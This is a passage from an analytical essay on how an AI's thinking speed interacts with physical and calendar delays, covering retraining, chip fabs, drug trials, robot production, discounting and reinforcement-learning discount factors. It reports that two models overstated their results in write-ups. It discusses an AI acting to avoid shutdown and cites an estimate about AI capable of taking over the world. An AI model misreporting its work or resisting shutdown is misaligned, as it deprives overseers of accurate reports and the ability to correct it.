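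| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The process takes about twice as long if the first run lasts 30 days, and about three times as long if it lasts 100 days. For an agent with a one-year deadline, the length of the first run could determine whether the process finishes in time. In the middle row, it finishes in time with a 30-day first run but four months late with a 100-day one.

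Better software can shorten training, whereas the chip factory in the speed-explosion example took six months however fast the engineers thought. As software improves, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time if the work divides well enough among its chips, though it gives up some improvement in quality. In a separate calculation, Davidson supposes that five doublings of software efficiency double the pace of research. A sixth doubling then halves the training time, so the whole cycle runs twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. On this calculation, retraining adds only about 20% to the time.

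The two results differ because the first assumes that research suddenly becomes ten times as fast while training takes as long as before, whereas the second assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. If using more chips does not shorten training much, the delay could be much longer than either figure.

Some improvements, such as better instructions, better tools and more efficient ways of running an existing AI model, need no new training run and could make up for the time spent on them within days. Davidson's model with retraining leaves these out, so it describes an AI that must train a better model to reach its goal, but overstates the wait for one that only needs its existing model to work better.

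### What companies had measured by late 2026

In October and November 2026, METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Epoch AI reported on how much AI was contributing to AI research. None of their figures isolates the effect of thinking speed, because the AIs also ran as many copies, worked longer hours than people and became more capable. A company could measure the effect of speed by giving some teams a faster mode of the same model, giving all teams the same compute for experiments, and comparing how long their projects take.

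The largest measured effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true multiple could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

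The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

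METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80% estimate.

A factor of two is well below the forecasts of 8 or 20, but those forecasts assumed that AI did all the research, which was not the case at Anthropic. The result is harder to reconcile with the first row of Davidson's table, where even unlimited thinking only doubles the pace. That row could still be right, because the table holds compute fixed and Anthropic's compute was growing.

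Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that Greenblatt, who guessed that full automation would bring a 20-fold speed-up, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So even people who expect a large speed-up eventually can underestimate the current one.

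Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

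OpenAI measured activity more than progress. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done, so the figure does not measure subjective time. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but the company's compute had grown too. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and compute might limit research more.

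An interruption that summer gave some evidence that compute was scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra for security reasons, and researchers' compute use on Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. That same week, they put about 85% of the freed compute into experiments on other models. If they had been short of ideas worth testing, more of those chips would probably have stood idle.

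The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at whether agents finished the work researchers gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. When an agent fails, a researcher has to step in, and the project moves at human speed until the problem is solved.

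Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but its internal index of model ability kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

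At the end of November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true, since AI could contribute a great deal to each model without raising the rate of improvement. But the October report is better evidence about pace because it is supported by an index.

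Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on eleven tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and conclude that AI could not yet automate the organisation. Another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), is closer to a test of the kind of invention that forecasts of a software explosion require. Two models tried to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

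Running Sol or Fable faster would have let them think of more ideas in the same time, but testing all of those ideas would have taken more compute. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so anyone who wanted to use their methods would first have had to spend time checking them.

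## Making and testing physical things

A company that finds a better training method can use it on computers it already owns. Someone who designs a better chip or a new medicine has to wait much longer to benefit, because a factory has to produce the chip and doctors have to test the medicine on patients. In the furnace example, this delay was *F*, the six months it took to make and install the lining. For chips and medicines, the delay can last years.

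Some of the time needed to make and test physical things goes on thinking. The rest goes on physical processes such as etching silicon, on queues for machines or patients, and on legal requirements such as permits. A fast thinker may still organise a queue better or finish a permit application sooner.

### From chip design to data centre

Engineers write a chip's design as code and check it in simulation before anyone makes it. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that demand for AI chips is pressing design teams to cut validation from years to months. Faster thinking helps more at this stage than at any later one, but the computers' speed still limits how quickly the simulations run.

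A chip factory, or "fab", then builds up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days for the most advanced chips. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, promises 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, by processing every wafer individually. It plans to start mass production in 2027, so it has yet to prove this at scale. If 15 days is realistic, wafers spend most of the usual 120 days waiting. An AI could schedule them better, but much of Rapidus's speedup comes from a different production process, and no fab can prioritize every order.

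Assembling the chips into packages and testing them can add another four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. There is also a queue for this step. The head of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, including the buildings and racks, so that finished chips do not end up in storage.

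A finished design therefore takes about five or six months to become a packaged chip, which is 40 to 50 subjective years for an AI with *s* = 100. If the first chips have a fault that only a new design can fix, most of that wait starts again.

| Step | Typical time | What takes the time | What a faster mind could shorten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and validation | Months to years | Thinking and simulation | Most of the thinking |
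| Wafer fabrication | About 120 days | Physical process and queues | Some of the queueing |
| Packaging and testing | 4 to 8 weeks | Physical process and queues | Some of the queueing |
| Installation | Depends on the data centre | Physical work, and waiting for the building | The planning |

All this assumes that a fab has room for the order. TSMC (2026) told investors in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Its second Arizona fab was already built by then, but the company did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. A large fab can hold 2,000 machines with an average of 50 pipes and other connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest, and engineers have to install and adjust them all. If the chips also need a new manufacturing process, going from development to full output takes five to seven years.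 TSMC plans volume production with its next major process, A14, in 2028, and the new chips will run 10% to 15% faster than the current generation at the same power.

Some of the time it takes to build a chip fab has little to do with physics. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the average time from permits and design to handover at 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and to construction that does not run around the clock.

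The gap is much smaller when counted only from groundbreaking. TrendForce reports a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The American fabs took an average of 736 days to start production and the Taiwanese ones 654. This suggests that much of today's difference arises before construction starts, although the older fabs were also simpler. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* notes that permits protect the public from environmental harm that companies may have no financial reason to prevent, but that the process can be slow and unpredictable.

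A fast-thinking AI could prepare the applications, plan the building work and find out sooner why a new fab's chips are failing. An agent in a hurry could also pay more for faster construction. Equipment makes up over 80% of a fab's cost, by Exyte's figures, so doubling the cost of construction would add less than 20% to the total. Taiwan's 19 months is a rough guide to how long well-organised construction would still take, and the machines would then need adjusting.

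### From drug candidate to approval

Medicines take longer still, because people have to use them long enough to show whether they work. One of the most advanced drugs designed with AI is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company says it finds a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. Even this step requires physical work, because the company's chemists still make and test 60 to 200 molecules per project.

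In an early (Phase IIa) trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the most effective dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported that by December 2024 the company had these results and was planning a larger trial to support approval.

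That Phase III trial began in July 2026, about 19 months later. The gap would probably have been longer if Insilico had not skipped an intermediate trial in China, a decision described in Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The new trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. In 2025, the median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). If Insilico takes as long, its last patient will finish treatment around November 2028.

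The company then has to analyse the results and apply for approval. By 18 December 2025, the Japanese drugmaker Takeda had positive Phase III results for its psoriasis pill zasocitinib (Dermatology Times, 2025). More than seven months later, the company still planned to submit the data to regulators (AJMC, 2026). The American regulator usually takes about a year to review a new drug. On a similar schedule, rentosertib would not reach the market until 2030.

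| Step for rentosertib | Time | What takes the time | What a faster mind could shorten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a candidate | 12 to 18 months on average at Insilico | Thinking and laboratory work | The thinking |
| Permission for human trials | Varies | Legal requirement | Preparing the application |
| Gap between Phase IIa and Phase III | About 19 months | Planning, queues and legal requirements | Much of the planning |
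| Enrolling Phase III patients | More than 16 months in the median trial | Queue | Some of the search for patients |
| Treating each patient | 52 weeks | Physical process, required by law | Nothing |
| Application and review | A year or more | Thinking, then a legal requirement | Writing the application |

Drugs approved in 2025 took a median of ten years to get from first human trial to approval, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Adding the traditional two and a half to four years for finding a candidate brings the total to 12.5 to 14 years. Insilico's methods would cut this to between 11 and 11.5 years, and an AI that found the candidate instantly would cut it to ten.

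But those ten years are longer than physically necessary. Gaps between trials typically added 17 months to a drug's development in 2024, down from 32 in 2022, according to figures in IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). The law requires the trials, but even without that requirement, a company would need most of them to find out whether its drug worked.

A more effective drug can also shorten its own trials, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Choosing better candidates also avoids failed trials. IQVIA (2026) found that 75% of small companies' AI-assisted drugs passed Phase I over the latest three years, a higher rate than for similar companies' other drugs. Phase I mainly tests safety, so passing it is only weak evidence that a drug works. Of Insilico's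 31 candidates, 13 have received permission for human trials and only rentosertib has reached Phase III.

### The industrial explosion

These times reflect today's factories and workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could greatly speed up physical production, in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phone cameras and microphones, gives each one advice, and reorganises factories. Forethought estimates that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the amount of manual labour. Together, these gains would multiply output by roughly ten. The shorter version of *The Industrial Explosion* puts this increase within a few years.

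This stage could start quickly because it needs no new kind of machine. But Forethought's factor of ten seems high for a first effect. A worker who assembles twice as many pumps needs twice as many parts, and a fab that already runs day and night would gain little from faster staff.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought estimates, by two methods, that the first doubling of their number would take about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

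The first estimate uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. At that rate, factories that made only more factories and machines would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and replacing the engineers and managers with cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

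Growth would then speed up as robots became easier to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. There are only twice as many robots after one year as at the start, but 512 times as many after five and a quarter years.

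The third stage consists of very small machines, whose size lets them build copies of themselves faster. Forethought uses animals as a guide to the possible speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* thought this too cautious, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. They may be right about the limit, but somebody would still have to use slower machines to develop the faster ones.

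### The case for long lags

None of these doublings can start until robots are good enough. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that most accounts of fast progress in robotics never specify which problems remain, and assume that intelligence alone can solve them. Robots also need data from the physical world, which takes calendar time to collect unless simulation can replace it.

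Once the robots work, somebody has to build factories to make them. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that building a factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West. Output cannot rise much above its current trend until the new factories open. Parts could also run short. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other machines use them.

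Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their historical cases show that a new industry can take years to build even when money is plentiful. In the Second World War, for example, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

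Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so a fast-thinking AI might do better. But they expect such robots to help only after the first few waves of production. Forethought similarly expects the early years to be slow, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but it will take years to make millions of humanoid robots after somebody develops a perfect one. They disagree mainly about how fast production grows later.

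A faster factory also needs faster suppliers. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI could speed up the supply of chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably in that industry's suppliers too. The essay makes a similar argument about research, listing 14 tasks that medical scientists do and classing only six as needing nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. These classifications are rough, but they support the idea that AI will speed up much of science by automating ordinary physical work rather than by thinking harder.

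Mines are probably the slowest part of the supply chain. Exploring a site and showing that it is worth mining typically takes more than a decade, planning and permits take nearly two more years, and construction takes another two and a half. People who expect an industrial explosion reply that a three-year construction time would not stop robots from doubling every year, because builders could start enough mines for eight times the current number of robots and open them all three years later.

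Starting construction on more and more mines can sustain long-run growth, but it does not make the first new mines open any sooner. Until they open, robot makers have to rely on existing mines, recycled metal and materials that other industries give up. An industry can therefore grow very fast for a decade and still be of little use to an agent whose deadline falls in the second year.

### When a faster industry helps

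A larger and better-equipped industry shortens *F* for everyone, including people who think at human speed. But building and equipping that industry also takes calendar time.

Suppose new robots will halve the time it takes to make and install the furnace lining, from six months to three, but will not be ready for two years. An AI with *s* = 100 that starts now has the lining in use after about a year, so the robots come too late to help. Starting when they arrive would shorten its break-even deadline from 2.04 years to about 1.8, but saving three months is not worth a two-year wait.

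For a project with a longer build time, waiting for faster robots can make sense. A fab that takes two and a half years to build and another year and a half to reach full output would be ready after four years. If robots that can do the same work in one year will be available two years from now, an agent that waits for them would have its fab after three. Both plans take too long for an agent with a two-year deadline.

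### Changing the machines that already exist

An agent with a short deadline can avoid most of this delay by choosing an invention that works on existing machines. TSMC's customers have to wait until 2028 for chips made with its A14 process, which will run 10% to 15% faster. If a programmer got 15% more useful work out of current chips, a company could send the new code to all its data centres within days. Both inventions might take an AI the same amount of thought.

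Greenblatt and Mallen apply this distinction to AI itself. Developers would need new fabs to make far more AI chips, but not to improve software or convert fabs that now make other products. They estimate about a 75% chance that developers could build an AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. This estimate assumes that AIs surpass the best human experts before 2040.

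Converting existing factories can raise output only until there is no capacity left to convert. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips made up about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so switching all of it to AI would have raised output less than sevenfold. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC is also converting equipment from an older process to a newer one, but such changes take physical work. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a car plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, according to Denain and Rivière.

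New software may still need testing or legal approval, and it cannot make a machine exceed the limits of its parts. For example, a control program cannot let a furnace run hotter than its lining can withstand. But if time is short, a modest software improvement to existing furnaces can be worth more than a better lining.

Suppose a new control program saves $2.5 million of fuel a year, a quarter as much as the lining, and costs $1 million to develop. An AI with *s* = 100 spends two weeks thinking, three weeks testing the program on working furnaces and one week installing it. The program breaks even just over six months from the start of the project. With an eighteen-month deadline, it makes a profit of about $2.5 million, while the lining loses more than $5 million. The lining is the better investment only if the deadline is more than about two and a half years away.

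## Which clock an agent's goals and discounting follow

The furnace examples all have a fixed calendar deadline, but many goals have no deadline. An agent may care less about outcomes the later they come, or it may expect its owner to switch it off at some unknown date. Whether thinking faster gives such an agent more reason to do research depends on whether it discounts by calendar time or by its own thinking time.

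### Four kinds of agent

Suppose four agents are considering the furnace lining, which takes four years of thinking at human speed plus a year of experiments and building. The table shows how much weight each agent gives to the first fuel savings.

| Agent | Weight at *s* = 1 | Weight at *s* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a deadline three calendar years away | None | Full |
| Discounts by 5% per calendar year | 77% | 95% |
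| Discounts by 5% per subjective year | 77% | 0.5% |
| Has a 5% chance of shutdown each calendar year | 77% | 95% |

The agent with the deadline would finish the lining two years late if it thought at human speed. At *s* = 100 it finishes after 1.04 years and has almost two years left to collect the savings. The extra speed can only help this agent, unless it costs too much.

Speed also helps an agent that discounts per calendar year, because the savings start after about one year instead of five. The benefit is small at 5% a year but large for a less patient agent. Suppose an agent discounts by 30% a year, pays the $10 million at the start, and expects the lining to last indefinitely. The fuel savings are worth $4.7 million to it today at human speed and $19 million at *s* = 100, so it should start the research only at the higher speed.

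The agent that might be shut down has the same figures for a different reason. It values later savings as much as earlier ones, but it may be shut down before it can collect them. People seem to respond to this kind of risk. In *AGI and the EMH*, tmychow, Halperin and Mazlish cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. They also cite a finding that people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

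An AI might differ from these people in two ways. If its goal is to save fuel, the lining will keep serving that goal after the AI is gone, so the AI only has to last until somebody installs the lining. The AI might also try to make shutdown less likely, since Bostrom expects most goals to give an agent a reason to survive. The risk of shutdown also may not depend on calendar time. If the owner stops the AI after a certain amount of computing, a faster AI reaches that limit sooner.

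If an agent discounts per subjective year, thinking faster shortens its horizon in calendar time. At 5% per subjective year and *s* = 100, a gain one calendar year away keeps 0.95<sup>100</sup> of its weight, or about 0.6%, compared with 95% at human speed. The delay that halves a gain's weight falls from thirteen and a half calendar years at human speed to seven weeks at *s* = 100.

If a project needs *W* years of thinking at human speed and *D* calendar years of waiting, this agent gives its first gains a weight of:

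0.95<sup>*W* + *sD*</sup>

The thinking takes *W* subjective years at any speed, so running faster doesn't shorten it for the agent. Each calendar year of waiting lasts *s* subjective years, so a faster agent discounts more over the same wait. At human speed, the savings from the lining are worth about $151 million to this agent today. At *s* = 100, they are worth about $9,400, far less than the $10 million it would have to spend.

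Thinking speed does not change how attractive a project is to an agent that discounts by subjective time, provided the project involves no waiting and its gains also come from thinking, like the mathematician's new method for proving theorems. The work and the gains then fall in the same subjective years at every speed. For an agent with a calendar deadline, greater speed would make the method more attractive.

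### Why the lag matters even if the date does not

Bostrom argues in footnote 17 that a constant discount rate need not end investment in space probes, because it shrinks the cost of a launch far in the future along with the gains. But the lag between the cost and the gains still matters.

Suppose a launch in year *t* costs *c* and brings in *b* after a lag of *d* years, and the agent keeps a fraction *δ* of an outcome's weight for each year of delay. The value of the launch today is:

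*δ*<sup>*t*</sup>(*bδ*<sup>*d*</sup> − *c*)

The launch date *t* changes the size of this value but not whether it is positive. If a launch is worthwhile this year, the same launch is worthwhile in 100 million years. Bostrom qualifies this with "modulo a constant factor", and the lag introduces one such factor, *δ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

That factor can decide whether the agent ever launches anything. With a ten-year lag and discounting of 5% per calendar year, a probe must return at least 1.7 times its cost. If the agent discounts per subjective year and has *s* = 100, the lag lasts a thousand subjective years, and the probe must return about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> times its cost. Postponing the launch changes neither requirement. Similarly, in research, an agent that finds the wait for a new lining too long this year will find it too long next year, unless the wait gets shorter.

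### Pausing while waiting

In 2010, users of an online forum discussed how uploaded minds should discount the future. One argued that subjective time was the right measure, because no time would pass for somebody frozen for a thousand years. Another replied that people seem to discount by calendar time, which might explain why so few are interested in having their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival.

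If discounting does follow subjective time, an agent can make future rewards count for more by pausing or running more slowly. Suppose the AI with *s* = 100 pauses during the year of experiments and building. The first savings are then discounted over only its four subjective years of thinking, so their weight rises from 0.5% to 81%. If it slows to human speed for that year instead, the weight is 77%, the same as for a human.

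Pausing does not protect the agent from outside events. As another user pointed out, somebody frozen for a million years should still discount heavily, because their civilisation might not survive. The discount for this kind of risk does not depend on how fast the agent runs. If the AI also has a 5% chance of shutdown each calendar year, pausing leaves the first savings with a weight of 77% instead of 81%. A paused AI also can't respond if an experiment goes wrong, unless somebody wakes it.

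One participant objected to treating the risk of death as a discount rate, because the risk is rarely steady and ordinary probabilities describe it better. This seems right for AI systems. A company is much more likely to replace a model in the month it releases a successor than in the month before. An AI that knew the release date would treat it more like a deadline than a steady risk.

Current AI agents can already pause, though they do so for efficiency. In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models three simulated jobs on a computer cluster that took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. Each model had to decide how long to wait before checking whether a job had finished. Checking too early meant having to check again, and checking late wasted time.

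Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them as they saw the results of earlier attempts. GPT-5.1's waits were fairly accurate from the start. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which worked only because all three jobs finished within that time. Waiting for a year of furnace tests is much harder to plan, but a language model does no thinking while it sleeps, so its subjective clock stops.

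### Lending between fast and slow minds

The forum users also expected slow minds to lend to fast ones. Suppose both discount by 5% per subjective year. A mind at human speed would lend $1 for a year if it got back at least $1.05, and a mind with *s* = 100 would repay up to $169. Any repayment between these amounts benefits both, and the fast mind may be able to afford it because it earns more. One user imagined that ordinary people, unable to compete with uploads intellectually, would live on the interest.

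Another user doubted that minds of very different speeds would deal with each other directly. A slow lender could not keep track of which fast borrowers were reliable, and a fast borrower would not have the patience to wait for a slow lender's decisions. Lenders and borrowers might need a chain of intermediaries between them, each somewhat faster than the last.

Borrowing could still give an AI that discounts per subjective year a reason to do research. The furnace lining costs $10 million and saves $10 million every year, which makes it a very good investment for a lender who wants 10% interest. The AI could develop the lining, borrow against the future savings and spend the money straight away. But this requires lenders who trust the AI, and a goal that money can serve. If the AI wants a particular furnace to burn less fuel, a loan would not let it have next year's reduction now.

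### Growth and interest rates

The interest rate depends partly on how fast people expect the economy to grow. tmychow and colleagues use a standard formula from economics:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

In the formula *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, *r* is the interest rate after inflation and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, including the chance that they die first. Expected growth is *g*, and *σ* measures how much people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest.

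Higher interest rates make slow research less attractive, because the money could earn more elsewhere in the meantime. At 3%, $1 million of fuel savings five years away is worth about $860,000 today, but at 31% it is worth only about $260,000. If an AI with *s* = 100 brings the same savings forward to 1.04 years, they are worth about $755,000 even at 31%. When people expect rapid growth, and interest rates are high as a result, fast thinking therefore adds more value, but any unavoidable waiting also removes more.

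This applies even to an agent that has no preference for steady consumption, as long as it can lend or borrow. If it can earn 31% by lending, it should not invest in research that returns 20%.

All of these rates are per calendar year, and growth can seem much slower to a fast mind. Hanson has suggested that an economy of brain emulations might double every month or faster. He expects a typical emulation to run fast enough to fit a career of a subjective century or more into one doubling, so that what it learned early stays useful throughout. If the economy doubles monthly, fitting a subjective century into each doubling requires *s* = 1,200.

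This economy becomes 4,096 times larger in a calendar year but grows by only 0.7% in a subjective year. Today's world economy grows by about 4.7% a year, doubling roughly every fifteen years, so a typical emulation would see slower growth than people do now. Skills and inventions would go out of date more slowly in subjective time, which makes learning and pure thought better investments.

If an emulation discounts by 5% per subjective year, even a physical investment that doubles its money in a month is a poor one, because the emulation values the future doubled sum at about 1% of what it invests. If most savers were emulations like this, interest rates would have to be far higher to persuade them to wait, unless they could pause themselves in the meantime.

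### Discounting per step in reinforcement learning

Whether real AI systems discount by the calendar or by their own activity depends partly on how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The training usually aims to maximise the sum

*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

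where *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the reward *k* steps from now and the discount factor *γ* (gamma) is between 0 and 1. As a rule of thumb, rewards matter for about 1/(1 − *γ*) steps. A factor of 0.999 gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps. This is about 17 minutes at one step a second, and 10 seconds at a hundred steps a second.

In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) distinguish "algorithmic time", counted in steps, from "physical time". If developers shorten the steps without changing the discount factor *γ*, the agent becomes more short-sighted in physical time. Raising *γ* to the power of the step length corrects this. At a hundred steps a second, a per-step factor of 0.99999 restores the 17-minute horizon.

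Even after this correction, Tallec and colleagues found that some standard training methods fail when steps are very short. Each action lasts so briefly that it barely affects the total reward, so small errors in the agent's estimates hide the difference between good and bad actions. Making an agent act faster can therefore require changing the training method as well as the discount factor.

Engineers who know how long a step takes can specify the horizon in seconds rather than in steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which trains controllers for an experimental type of engine, sets the discount factor *γ* to one minus the step length divided by the desired horizon. With steps of 10 time units and a horizon of 100, *γ* is 0.9.

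OpenAI made a similar conversion for the video game Dota 2, which its system played in steps of 0.133 seconds. During one training run, OpenAI raised *γ* from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the time for a reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. If the system had taken ten times as many steps per second with the same values of *γ*, those times would have been 4.6 and 30 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that a skilled system won more often after further training with longer horizons, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes.

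### How developers train language-model agents

Most language model training uses no discounting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor *γ* to 1. Many give a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does for agents that take many steps. Without discounting, a correct result earns the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100.

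A discount factor below 1 per token would favour shorter answers, regardless of how fast the model writes them. With *γ* = 0.9999, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens would keep 37% of its reward, whether the model took three minutes to write it or fifteen seconds. Waiting for a tool would reduce the reward by almost nothing, because the model writes no tokens while it waits. In effect, the model would discount by subjective time, which would stop during each wait.

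Some methods count turns instead, where a turn is one response from the model, often followed by a tool call. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts rewards turn by turn, and *VETTA* (2026) uses separate discount factors for turns and tokens. A file search that takes half a second and an experiment that takes eight hours can each count as one turn.

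Other developers do reward speed in clock time. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a reward for finishing a task sooner than a reference time, which encourages the model to run tools in parallel. Kimi K2.5's training also rewarded time saved by parallel work, but according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its developers reduced this reward to zero by the end of training so that only success at the task counted. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains models under explicit time limits that cover both the model's generation and its tool calls.

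Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, estimate how much reward a good agent earns per unit of time. They then subtract from each action's reward the amount that agent would earn in the time the action takes. If the rate is 2 points an hour, a three-hour experiment that earns 5 points scores −1, while a one-hour experiment that earns 3 points scores +1. A small model trained this way did 19.2% better than one trained in the usual way on a set of machine-learning tasks with the same time budget, and 85.7% better on training a small language model.

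Under this pricing, if faster thinking lets an agent earn more per hour, it gives up more for each hour it waits, even though it measures time by the calendar. An AI that could do other valuable work would then have a reason to avoid slow experiments, unless it could do that work while the experiments ran.

### What this implies about the models' goals

Training makes some behaviour more likely, but several different goals could produce the same behaviour, so a model's goals cannot be inferred directly from its discount factor. A model trained with a factor of 1 may not care about the distant future, because training stops counting rewards when the task ends. Similarly, a model rewarded for speed may not want to finish quickly in other settings.

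*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value placed on a reward falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. This kind of curve fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The delays were in calendar months. Running the same model faster would not change the questions or the model's weights, so there is no reason to expect different answers.

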